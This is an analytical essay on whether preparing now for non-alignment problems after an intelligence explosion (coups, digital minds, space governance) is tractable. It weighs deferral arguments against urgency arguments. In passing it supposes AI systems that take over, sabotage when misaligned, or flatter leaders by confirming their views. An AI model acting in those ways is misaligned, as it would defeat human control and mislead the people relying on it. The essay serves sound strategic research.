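# Preparing now for problems that arise after an intelligence explosion: can the work succeed?

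## The question and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research, and technological progress in general becomes many times faster. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965, reasoning that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. Much discussion of how to prepare concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. But an explosion would also raise problems that would remain even if every AI system were well aligned, including who holds power, how people should treat digital minds and who may claim the resources of space. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about whether working on these problems today can achieve anything, since the work gets little feedback and AI systems may soon be able to do it better.

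### How an explosion would work

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, describes a cycle that begins when AI systems can do all or most of the work of AI research. A company uses many copies of them to improve the next model, which arrives sooner than it otherwise would. That model is better at the research, so the one after it arrives sooner still. If the cycle runs long enough, it ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

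The cycle may not speed up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of a first generation of AI researchers that doubles the performance of its successors, which then improve performance only 1.5-fold. In that case, progress surges briefly and then slows. Acceleration continues only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance. Based on past efficiency gains in software, they put the chance of that at roughly even.

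Their main claim, that AI would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade, does not depend on the cycle. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers who could do the same work remotely. It grows at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI's contribution is small, but once AI contributes as much as humans do, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

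MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold. This allows for discoveries growing more slowly than effort, because the easy ones are made first and researchers each contribute less when more of them work in parallel. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because laboratories and experiments cannot speed up as much as thinking can. Even in their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and the self-improvement cycle never starts, AI research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. The century is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science might advance faster while drug development, with its slow human trials, lags. The calculation could also fail altogether if some tasks that resist automation hold back all other progress, an objection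 that 80,000 Hours itself lists.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how such a speed would affect decisions by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 happened in the ten years after 1925. The Cuban missile crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, would begin in late 1928 and last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

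If thought, argument and elections also ran ten times faster, the same history would simply play out sooner, so speed alone is not the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is closer to what they expect from an intelligence explosion, because human brains, terms of office and treaty negotiations would not speed up along with the research.

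By late 2026 AI was already speeding up its own development, according to the best outside estimate. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), from 80,000 Hours, reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI's own help explained about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely on its own, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. Forecasters disagree about what comes next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance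 of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a higher estimate. The futurist Naam (2026) had made the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* shortly before METR reported.

### Problems other than alignment

Post-explosion problems are problems other than alignment that arise or become critical during or after an intelligence explosion. The literature has no settled name for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse write of "grand challenges", a wider category that includes a takeover by misaligned AI. Dickens (2025) uses "post-alignment problems" in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*. Five of these problems come up repeatedly.

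Of these problems, concentrated power could arrive earliest. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can desert him. An army and civil service made of obedient AI systems would remove that check. Whoever commanded them, whether a president or the head of a company, could keep power indefinitely.

Digital minds are AI systems that may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so companies may create vast numbers of these minds without knowing it. Human rights would also be hard to apply to digital minds. For example, if every running copy of an AI system had a vote, a system could win elections by copying itself faster than the others.

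Another problem is who will control resources in space. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and a state or company that reached the rest first could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance without attacking anyone.

New weapons, such as engineered pathogens or swarms of insect-sized drones, could become cheap to build before anyone has a defence against them. A subtler problem is damage to public reasoning. AI systems could spread falsehoods widely by arguing better than any lawyer, or people might protect themselves by refusing to listen to any argument, including good advice from AI.

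Dickens's list is longer and includes permanent mass unemployment, the treatment of animals, and moral error, meaning the danger that humanity uses enormous power to act on a mistaken ethics. These problems have little in common beyond their timing. Defending against a pathogen is partly an engineering problem, while the status of digital minds is partly a philosophical one, so a method that works on one problem may be useless on another.

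### Tractability

Calls to prepare have become common. In September 2026 some leading AI researchers warned that the world was not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. In November Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at the policy institute RAND, said in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now was the time to prepare. Such warnings show at most that the problems are serious. Whether preparation would help depends on tractability, which is how much progress an extra unit of work produces.

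The term comes from a method for comparing problems that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014. As the EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets it out, the value of extra work is the product of three ratios:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
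- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the intermediate units and gives the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people work on the legal status of digital minds, that a full solution would do 1,000 units of good, and that 1% more work solves 0.1% of the problem. One more person is a 2% increase, which solves 0.2% of the problem and does 2 units of good. If tractability is zero, the extra person does no good, no matter how much good a full solution would do or how few people work on the problem.

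Writers on the subject often conflate neglectedness with tractability. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AI, including alignment, while a single conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000. That comparison is evidence of neglectedness. For tractability, the article relies mainly on the fact that humans choose how to design and deploy AI, and so have some influence over the outcome. But humans also choose whether to fight wars, so having a choice shows only that tractability is above zero, not how far above.

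The formula is also hard to apply because it uses the percentage of a problem solved. Progress on malaria can be measured by counting deaths, but nobody knows what it would look like to solve 10% of the problem of distributing galaxies justly.

### Work without feedback

A feedback loop is a way of learning from results whether work is succeeding, soon enough to correct it. A vaccine trial has a good feedback loop. Researchers assign volunteers at random to receive the vaccine or a placebo, wait some months and count the infections in each group. If the two counts are close, the developers learn that the vaccine has failed, even without a correct theory of immunity. They can then change the dose or abandon the vaccine.

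Suppose a lawyer drafts a property regime for other star systems, under which no probe may leave the Solar System without broad international consent and each living person receives an equal share of whatever the probes reach. The regime cannot be tested beforehand, because evidence on how it works would begin to arrive only after the probes had left. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would need about a decade to reach even the nearest ten star systems. They also think that settlers could defend a star system fairly easily against latecomers, so a bad allocation might become permanent at about the time that anybody could see it was bad. Until then, the lawyer has only loose historical comparisons, such as colonial land claims, and the criticism of colleagues, who can catch contradictions in the draft but cannot find out whether the regime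 would keep the peace.

Some post-explosion problems allow early feedback. A developer can test today whether a model refuses to help with an illegal seizure of power, and a government can see within months whether its officials are using AI advice well. But Dickens thinks that for the problems on his list, "you have no idea how much progress you're making" or how much work remains, and he compares them to philosophical questions on which people have made very little progress in 300 years. If he is right, people could work on such a problem for a decade without noticing that they had achieved nothing.

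### Three further doubts

Swamping happens when later AI work on a question is so large that earlier human work adds almost nothing. Unlike the lack of feedback, this difficulty arises because others will probably work on the same problems after today's researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think that many preparations cannot wait, accept that swamping will happen in some areas. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. Research on digital minds or space law could likewise be swamped by the work of AI advisers, which are systems able to do research and give strategic advice at or above the level of human experts.

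The natural response is deferral, which means leaving a problem until AI advisers can help with it. Several writers call this "punting", and *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a way to decide when to do it. The essay defines the early period as the time before AI multiplies the capacity for strategic research about a hundredfold. Its rough guess is that this period will last another five years, with a range of one and a half to fifteen. A timely question is one that somebody needs answered before the early period ends. The percentage of a problem solved should count only progress that would not have happened anyway, so even sound work on other questions may add nothing to it.

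Early work could also entrench bad ideas or rules. An idea or rule is entrenched when it becomes hard to change after its adoption, whether or not it is sound. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as a reason to get good rules in place soon. But a bad rule could last as long, and a treaty on star systems written now would reflect very little thought about the subject. The risk is greatest in a policy window, a short period in which a crisis or political change makes a reform possible, because officials in a hurry may adopt whatever proposal is available, including one that its inventors still consider unfinished.

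The remaining doubt is whether explaining post-explosion problems could intensify a race, a competition in which companies or states give up caution to avoid falling behind. Explaining why these problems matter means explaining how much the winner stands to gain, and a government that learns that the first power to exploit the Solar System could dominate all the others may decide to hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the opposite could also happen. Leaders who understood how rich everyone could become might care more about a safe transition than about a slightly larger share, but they would have to believe that the winner will split the gains.

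## The view that these problems should be left to future AI

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion think that almost nobody should be working on post-explosion problems today. They accept that the problems are serious but claim that waiting does almost no harm, because by the time anybody needs an answer, either humanity will have lost control or AI will have found a better answer than anyone could find now. One argument for this view depends on whether alignment succeeds, while a separate argument is based only on how much research will be done later.

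### The two-branch argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who reject the argument as a general rule, give a short and fair version of it. In full, it has five premises:

1. Post-explosion problems arise, and the chances to influence them run out, only after superintelligence exists.
2. Superintelligence will be either catastrophically misaligned or aligned.
3. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and nothing that people have worked out about digital minds or space law will affect what happens next.
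4. If it is aligned, it will be able to solve the remaining problems at least as well as people could have done by starting early.
5. Whoever directs an aligned superintelligence will use it to solve those problems, and not only for their own benefit.

If all five hold, work on alignment can change which case comes about, while other work makes no difference in either case. This is true whatever the odds of catastrophic misalignment, so someone who puts them at 90% and someone who puts them at 5% can both accept the argument. That may be why it appeals to both pessimists and optimists.

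A stark version of this view appears in *we're all in this together*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its writer claims that money and power "won't be useful if we all die" and won't be useful in a utopia either, so their only use now is to influence whether alignment is solved in time. The writer applies this even to the head of OpenAI, who would live no better in a utopia than anyone else and would die too if things went wrong.

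In March 2026, a commenter with the username calebp gave a milder version of this view in reply to Dickens's essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*. If the problems are tractable for humans, calebp wrote, "they'll be tractable for human-level AIs". calebp allowed that AI may be worse at philosophy than at tasks whose results are easier to check, but still expected very powerful systems to be better philosophers than people are now.

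That remark raises a problem for anyone who wants to start early. If humans can make progress on the status of digital minds, AI advisers can too, and probably faster, while if humans can't, starting now achieves nothing. Early work would help only with a problem that people can solve and that needs to be solved before the advisers arrive.

Most of the dispute is about the premises on timing and on how people will use the technology, and both can be tested against evidence. Past treaties and reforms give evidence of how long such work takes, and governments have a record of ignoring good advice. The premise about ability is harder to judge because nobody has yet seen AI settle a question in ethics. Whether a misaligned superintelligence would take over is a question for alignment research. The division into two cases may be incomplete, because an AI adviser might have a fault that falls well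 short of catastrophe, such as a habit of telling leaders that their existing views are correct.

### The swamping argument

The second argument for deferral does not depend on concerns about alignment. It holds that future AI will do so much more work on these problems that anything people do now will matter little. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this would be true of chemists who search for drugs by hand.

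Work done now may save a future AI system very little time. Suppose there are 1,000 promising compounds, and each takes a researcher a year to test. Ten chemists test ten of them in one year. Five years later, an AI system arrives that does the work of 10,000 researchers. It could test all 1,000 compounds in just over five weeks, and the chemists' earlier work shortens that by about nine hours.

The chemists may still have done something worthwhile. If one of their ten compounds works, patients can have it five years earlier. But that is the only gain, and the sooner the AI arrives, the smaller it is.

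Most research has no fixed list of compounds to get through, so how much early work adds depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose people have already put 100 researcher-years into a question and each doubling of the total brings the same amount of progress. Ten more researcher-years today add about a seventh of a doubling. Once AI has added 10,000 researcher-years, the same ten add about a seven-hundredth of a doubling. This swamping depends on the AI researchers studying the same things, so human work on something they would never have looked at would keep its full value.

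A thousandfold gap between early and late effort is plausible at the growth rates MacAskill and Moorhouse use. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, a field with the equivalent of 16 AI researchers would have the equivalent of 10,000 two years later, provided its share of that effort stayed the same.

The argument may be stronger for some post-explosion problems than for drugs. A drug developed five years early treats patients during those years, but nobody will be dividing up other star systems in that time. Finding a theory of how to divide them five years early therefore helps only if it leads to an agreement that people have to reach in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept something close to this argument for nanotechnology and for technologies that reshape human preferences. They expect both to come late and see limited value in preparing for them now, although they would like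 a few people to build up expertise.

This view is weakest in assuming that somebody will spend the 10,000 researcher-years on the question. A vast supply of AI researchers does not help if their owners don't want the question studied. Drug companies will pay for drug discovery, but the companies that own digital minds may have less interest in learning what they owe those minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressure to train AI systems to prefer servitude, or to deny being sentient whether or not they are.

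### Bostrom's advice to postpone philosophy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general case for waiting in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. Bostrom argues that a discovery moves information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value lies in having the information sooner. If somebody else would have proved a theorem a year later, proving it now gains one year of knowing the theorem. That year is usually not worth much unless people can use the result at once or build on it in other urgent work.

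Bostrom applies this view to philosophy. Superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human intelligence, would be better than today's thinkers at answering fundamental questions. He therefore suggests postponing "some of the eternal questions" and working instead to make it more likely that humanity has competent successors to answer them. On this reasoning, people who care about philosophical truth for its own sake should do less philosophy for a while.

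When he wrote, Bostrom thought the explosion might still be many decades away. A shorter wait strengthens his case, because if AI would find an answer in five years rather than fifty, finding it now gives people only five extra years to use it.

This doesn't make him a supporter of the two-branch argument, though. His examples of questions that can wait are metaphysics, cosmology and string theory, not the law on digital minds. He asks for work on problems that are important, urgent and responsive to extra effort. His recommendations include strategic analysis and building a network of capable people and donors, as well as technical safety research. He also wants developers to commit early to the principle that superintelligence should benefit everyone.

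It isn't always obvious whether a post-explosion problem is an eternal question in Bostrom's sense. Philosophers have puzzled over what consciousness is for centuries, and waiting a few more years for an answer would presumably do little harm. But before a theory of consciousness is ready, somebody might have to decide whether a company may create a billion copies of a system that might be conscious. Deferring the theory is then reasonable only if there is a stopgap rule, which people have to write.

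One participant in *Superintelligence 29*, a session of an online reading group on the book, disagreed with Bostrom completely. This reader argued that philosophy lagged furthest behind of any field, that the hardest questions in the book were about what "value" means, and that the ideal policy would be to slow science down until philosophy caught up. The objection is fair where developers must settle a philosophical question in order to build the successors at all. Bostrom's answer, two chapters earlier, is that developers can leave much of this philosophical work to the AI as well.

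### Obeying people and acting ethically

People use "aligned" in two senses, and the two-branch argument depends on both. In the usual sense, an aligned AI system does what its developers or users intend. In a more demanding sense, it works out what is right and does that. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* bases its definition on avoiding a loss of control and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. A government could achieve both and keep the benefits for itself.

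The conclusion follows only if "aligned" changes meaning partway through the argument. If it means obedient, an aligned superintelligence that belongs to a dictator will help the dictator, so the problem of concentrated power remains, and the AI makes that power very secure. If it means ethical, the argument leaves out a third case, in which an AI never takes over but faithfully serves a selfish owner.

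Even an AI that had solved ethics might not act on the solution. Dickens points out that moral philosophers are close to agreement that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. The AI would have to do what is right even when people want something else, and companies don't normally pay for an AI that does that.

Some philosophers think that a superintelligence would have good goals whatever its makers intended. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* distinguishes two arguments for this view. The first is that intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other. Dung replies that this misconstrues what people mean when they call intelligence and goals independent. The second combines moral realism, the view that there are moral facts whatever anybody thinks, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who recognises a moral fact is motivated to act on it.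 Neither would save the two-branch argument, because if superintelligence were bound to be good, there would be no misaligned branch, and alignment research could stop along with all the other preparatory work.

A more promising reply is to give the AI an abstract standard, rather than have it simply serve its owner's present wishes, and leave it to work out what the standard requires. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. The rationale is that a superintelligence is more likely than people are to be right. His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better and were more like the people they hope to be. The AI acts only where those improved wishes agree. Bostrom thinks this design could reduce conflict over who builds superintelligence, since the builders would have no more say over the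 outcome than anyone else. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept it, because each expects that better-informed people would agree with him.

Bostrom admits that the proposal is only a sketch, and it raises one of the deferred problems again. Somebody has to decide whose wishes count, and digital minds are among the doubtful cases he lists. He suggests starting with all living adults and letting the result determine whether to include others. That may work, but the system's owner would still have to agree to install a standard that takes away most of its own power. Persuading companies and governments to do so is political work that has to happen before the system is running.

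Another way to defend the claim that only alignment needs work is to define alignment more broadly. The commenter calebp says that much of the work of getting AI systems used on the other problems is part of solving alignment. This definition makes the claim easier to defend, but it also covers much of the work that the two-branch argument was supposed to rule out, such as efforts to stop one person from controlling the AI.

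The best reply to the worry that I. J. Good's machine could end up in the wrong hands is that its owner might not have listened to early research either. An obedient AI can still give honest advice about digital minds or space law to an owner who asks for it. An owner who ignores a superintelligent adviser is unlikely to change course because of a paper that a human published in 2026. The risk of the wrong people controlling AI is therefore a strong reason to work now on who controls it, but a much weaker reason to work on detailed answers that a decent owner could ask for later.

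### Why alignment is an exception

Anyone who would leave these problems to future AI also has to explain why alignment research should not wait. AI could put 10,000 researcher-years into alignment as easily as into pharmacology. If the prospect of better researchers later made present work pointless, there would be no reason to work on alignment now either.

People who would leave these problems to future AI usually make an exception for alignment, because developers need alignment methods before they run a superintelligence and it may be too late to apply them afterwards. This is a good reason, but it depends on timing and could apply to other problems too. A safeguard against an AI-assisted coup should be exempt for the same reason if a country needs it before AI advisers could design one and persuade anybody to adopt it. Earlier work can also be useful even if AI does far more research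 later, just as a drug developed five years early helps the patients who take it in those years. To show that a particular problem can wait, someone who wants to defer it has to say when people will need the answer and when AI will be able to provide it.

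## The view that only questions which cannot wait deserve work now

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a February 2026 essay, proposes a rule based on those two dates. Lizka, who works at Forethought, an organisation that studies very fast AI progress, wrote it with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar. They want people who work on AI strategy (research on how the transition to advanced AI will go and what to do about it) to concentrate on questions that somebody has to answer before AI can do much of the thinking, even if other questions seem more important.

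Proponents of this view want the rule to guide a good part of the field's effort, but not all of it. They apply it more broadly than people who think everything except alignment can wait, because they also include the alignment of superintelligence among the areas where work should wait unless somebody can show that a question is urgent.

### The case for working just in time

Lizka and her co-authors start from the swamping argument, but they exempt work that people use before the extra research capacity arrives or that helps bring it about. They add that AI strategy has more open questions than researchers have time for.

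Someone who spends a year on an early paper about dividing up galaxies could have spent it on a decision that a government will make in 2028, which nobody working in 2035 can help with. If researchers had time for everything, the paper might be worth writing even if it saved a later AI system only an hour. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a companion essay from January 2026 by Lizka, Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, treats the choice of what to work on as a division of labour across time. Only people around before the first big changes can work on them, while later and probably more numerous people can work on what follows.

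The argument relies on fairly continuous progress, in which AI causes small upheavals before large ones and is already a useful adviser when the hardest decisions arrive. The companion essay also discusses a "silent" intelligence explosion, in which AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. There would then be few early upheavals to manage, so it would make more sense to prepare to automate safety research and leave most other problems to the superintelligence.

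They doubt that things will go this way. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, and today's AI systems already seem close to being able to transform parts of society. About a billion people were using chatbots every week by the start of 2026. That shows how quickly AI can spread, but it is weaker evidence for the claim the argument depends on, that good strategic advice will come before dangerous capabilities.

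Researchers often choose their questions in other ways. Some think the strategy is settled and only needs to be carried out. Others start from whatever will matter most in the end, or follow their curiosity because they feel too lost to set priorities. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Lizka and her co-authors accept that all of these approaches have a place, but think too few people ask what humans need to understand over the next few years. The paper persuaded at least one reader on the forum LessWrong, who wrote of having made "major mistakes" in choosing what to work on.

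### When the early period ends

Strictly speaking, the early period ends a month or two after the hundredfold increase, to give the new research capacity time to produce results. The estimate of five years, with a range of one and a half to fifteen, is a rough guess rather than the output of a model.

AI help with strategic research could grow very quickly once it starts. Suppose AI systems do as much of this research as people do today, and the amount they do then grows 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse give for AI research effort in general. Total capacity for strategic research would go from twice today's level to a hundred times today's level in about 17 months, assuming strategy keeps its share of all AI research.

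Nobody knows how much will happen before then, because nobody knows which abilities AI systems will acquire first. If they become good at strategy early, the period may be fairly quiet. If they learn to design weapons or run armies first, people will have to make some dangerous decisions largely on their own.

The width of the range also makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a legislature must decide in four years whether police forces may replace officers with AI systems. That question is timely if the early period lasts five years but could wait if it lasts two. If the period lasts fifteen years, a decision due in twelve is timely as well. Many questions will be borderline in this way. Treating them as timely seems reasonable, because wasting some research on a question that could have waited is less bad than leaving somebody to make a decision without research to draw on.

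The same reasoning applies after the early period. Even deep into an intelligence explosion, waiting will bring more and better AI research, so it will still make sense to put off whatever can wait.

### The questions they would put first

*Which questions can't we punt?* sorts the priority questions into five groups:

- Understanding the early period. For example, will a few companies come to control the most capable AI, or will most of the business move to firms that build applications on top of it?
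- Preparing for early challenges. Which of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work of government and business?
- Looking ahead. Which choices made in the early period will be hard to reverse?
- Finding out what people can influence. Which kinds of work would it be best to automate first, and could anyone change the order?
- Clarifying basic concepts. When is an AI system more like an agent than a tool, and what about a system made up of other systems?

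The rule is most convincing when applied to the question about checks and balances. A government weakens the check that officials and soldiers provide each time it replaces some of them with obedient AI systems. It might do so to save money, years before any AI could give good advice on constitutional design. By the time the damage is obvious, the people who would have to repair it may no longer have the power to do so.

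Shaping the order in which AI changes things may be among the largest influences people have. Funders could, for instance, speed up tools that help people reason or coordinate, so that they are in use before AI poses harder problems. The same tools could help people with bad intentions collude, so somebody has to work out which kinds to encourage and what to guard against.

The group on basic concepts stands out because it seems far from any decision due in the next five years. Lizka and her co-authors include it partly because they think AI may learn to do research within an existing set of concepts before it learns to invent better ones. For example, if thousands of AI researchers studied how to give each AI system fair representation in elections before anyone had worked out what counts as one system, they might produce a lot of careful work that nobody could use. A few people who clarified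 the concept beforehand could make all of that work more valuable.

This is plausible, but it depends on a guess about which skills AI will acquire last. One early reader was sceptical, arguing that conceptual work is the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. If so, researchers would get the weak feedback that worries Dickens, and could spend the whole early period on a concept that turns out to be useless.

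### The foresight horizon

People need some idea of what comes after the early period if they are to end it in a good position. Lizka and her co-authors recommend looking only as far as a "foresight horizon", beyond which they don't expect to reach conclusions worth trusting. As a rough guide, they suggest studying what might happen between the end of the early period and the point when the world economy has grown a hundredfold. They think most future change will come after that.

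Reasoning backwards from a distant goal, such as a just division of the galaxies, to what people should do in 2027 is possible in principle but difficult, because each step passes through a period very unlike the present, in which people and AI systems will have a vast range of options. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plan needs five judgements about successive periods, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 17%. That could be worth taking if the prize is large enough, but most people who make such plans probably feel more confident than that.

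Forethought gives an example of how badly people can judge a technology's future, even when they understand the technology and are optimistic about it. The example is hypertext, the linking of documents that the web later made familiar. In 1991 its supporters argued that it could be useful to a small community of knowledge workers, but thought it would be hard to reach as many readers as serious books do. This illustrates the kind of error to expect, though one failed forecast, picked with hindsight, doesn't prove that long-range foresight is hopeless.

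The near future is also hard to predict. Lizka and her co-authors describe current understanding of the early period as shallow. They think people can forecast single quantities reasonably well, but that this isn't enough to find where action would help.

Still, people who work on the early period can find out sooner whether they were right, an advantage that proponents of the rule don't stress. Someone who predicts in 2026 that AI will weaken a particular check on executive power may learn by 2029 whether it did, and can then revise the theory behind the prediction. A theory about how to divide galaxies can't be tested that soon. The rule therefore tends to select questions with better feedback, although its proponents justify it by the coming abundance of AI research.

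### What to postpone

For problems that arise late in the transition, Lizka and her co-authors would assume that a question should wait unless there is a positive reason to work on it now. It isn't enough that the area is important and few people work in it, because work that AI would soon have done anyway has very low tractability.

This view allows some general exceptions. It is often worth finding out when a problem will arise, because nobody can apply the rule without knowing that. Work that makes AI help with strategy available sooner is also an exception, as is work on scenarios in which a problem arises unusually early.

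The verdicts on particular fields, which they hold less firmly than the rule itself, mostly divide each field instead of accepting or rejecting it whole:

| Field | Postpone | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems; what legal systems do today and whether other institutions could do it |
| Alignment | Plans for superintelligence that assume it will arrive in a world otherwise like today's | Risks from earlier systems; AI that people can trust with harder tasks later |
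| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI would make possible | Defences against nearer threats; coalitions that would resist later coups |
| Space | How to split up galaxies and enforce the agreement | Useful concepts; coalitions; a rough survey of what may happen soon after the early period |
| Deals with AI systems | What a misaligned system would have to want in order to accept a deal instead of resorting to sabotage | Whether systems able to make deals will exist before people want to make them |
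| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different kinds of statements by AI systems about their own experience | Which systems might matter morally, and when; provisional protections |

The more distant a problem is, the more general a question about it must be to deserve attention now. A detailed design for property rights in other star systems is too specific, but a concept that would help later designers may be worth working on.

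Coalitions appear twice in the last column, surprisingly for a theory about research. Lizka and her co-authors don't assume that everyone will quickly accept strategic advice from AI. Groups that form around an idea in the early period may last well into the next one, and a group that already opposes AI-assisted coups could adopt a better defence when AI finds one. Without such a group, that defence might have no supporters.

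The conclusion about AI welfare is among the least secure. It depends on the assumption that large numbers of digital minds with moral claims will not exist very soon, and nobody has a test that could confirm this. One reader who accepted much of the rest thought that protections that require few resources deserved more work now, because early norms about AI systems may last.

Space governance shows why it matters to separate urgent questions from those that can wait within a single field. Lizka and her co-authors expect agreements on galaxies to come only after the early period, when people will have far better advice. But in November 2026, Forethought released a podcast in which Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack, who had worked on space governance there, discussed whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. They also considered whether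 the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. This would not require probes to other stars and might happen before AI is much help with strategy. The question might therefore be one that cannot wait, and a researcher who had put off all work on space governance would have missed it.

Lizka and her co-authors still recommend a small first attempt at questions that seem able to wait, partly in case they are wrong about which ones can. They don't specify what share of effort should go to this. The right share depends on how likely AI is to do the work in time, and one reader who was less sure of that argued for a considerably larger one.

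### Preparations that take years

The rule works best for questions that need only thought. One reader pointed out that strategy is among the most purely cognitive kinds of work, while other preparations depend on things that take time no matter how much anyone knows. The reader's main example was monitoring for dangerous pathogens and defending against them, which requires equipment and trained staff as well as a plan. Building a coalition also takes time, because people have to learn to trust each other.

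Suppose, with invented dates, that engineered pathogens become cheap to make in seven years, that good AI advisers arrive in five, and that a monitoring network takes four years to build. Someone who looks only at when the problem arises will think that the advisers come two years early. But work on the network has to begin in three years, two years before there are any advisers to consult. The date to compare with the end of the early period is therefore:

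latest starting date = date of the problem − time the preparation takes

AI might shorten the preparation too. If it cut the building time to two years, starting in year five would be just soon enough. Relying on this is risky because the network needs buildings, permits and cooperation between governments, and a delay of a few months would leave people unprotected when the threat arrived.

This objection corrects the rule but doesn't refute it, because the test was always about when people have to decide. *Which questions can't we punt?* also leaves some room for long delays. One of its questions is whether defences against later biological threats should start in the early period. Another, about how beings of very different size and intelligence could live together well, may take so long to think through that people need to begin now. But Lizka and her co-authors don't estimate how long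 preparations take in each field, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that a monitoring network can wait when only some of the research behind it can.

### Handing strategy over to AI

Another reader wondered whether the argument undermined the case for its authors' own jobs. If AI will soon do most strategic research, it isn't clear why an organisation such as Forethought should do any instead of putting all its effort into making the handover to AI go well.

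The rule already counts work on the handover as timely, because getting better AI help sooner makes every later question easier. Lizka's organisation published some work of this kind in 2026, with pieces on AI tools for strategic awareness and collective reasoning in February and one on tools for coordination in April. But if everyone dropped all other work, nobody would study the decisions that come before the handover, which are the ones where present work matters most.

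It is also hard to delegate work you have never done. The reader who raised the challenge compared delegating to hiring, which is easier if you know how to do the job. Lizka and her co-authors worry that early AI systems will overwhelm researchers with plausible but worthless text. People who have tried to work out for themselves which checks and balances will fail should be better at spotting such text.

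The same reader suggested that doing strategy might even be the best way to prepare for the handover, because it produces examples that AI systems can learn from. By that reasoning, a paper on dividing up galaxies could still be worth writing, as a good example for the AI systems whose work will eventually replace it.

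## The view that many preparations must be made before the explosion

Lizka and her co-authors want researchers to show that a question is urgent before they work on it. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, this is often easy to show. They accept that some preparations can wait for aligned superintelligence, but for nearly every problem they list, waiting fails for at least one reason. Some problems arrive before any AI that could solve them. Others arrive late but require early action because people are setting precedents now, institutions move slowly, or rivals will strike a bargain only while they don't know who will win.

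### Problems that arrive before the help

A coup is the clearest example. Somebody could use only moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company before there was a superintelligence to ask for help. Asking later wouldn't work either, because whoever had seized power would control the superintelligence too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by misaligned AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill explained why by treating the ability to take over as a product:

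ability to take over = strategic ability × power held at the start

Suppose, using invented numbers, that power multiplied by strategic ability must reach 100 for success. A president who starts with 50 units of power needs AI that supplies 2 units of strategic ability, while an AI system that starts with 1 unit of power needs 100 units of strategic ability. The formula is crude, since an ambitious president must also deal with courts and rivals, but it shows why the president could plausibly succeed first.

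AI that helps design pathogens could arrive before AI that gives good advice on controlling them. AI may also distort public debate before anyone can use AI to repair it.

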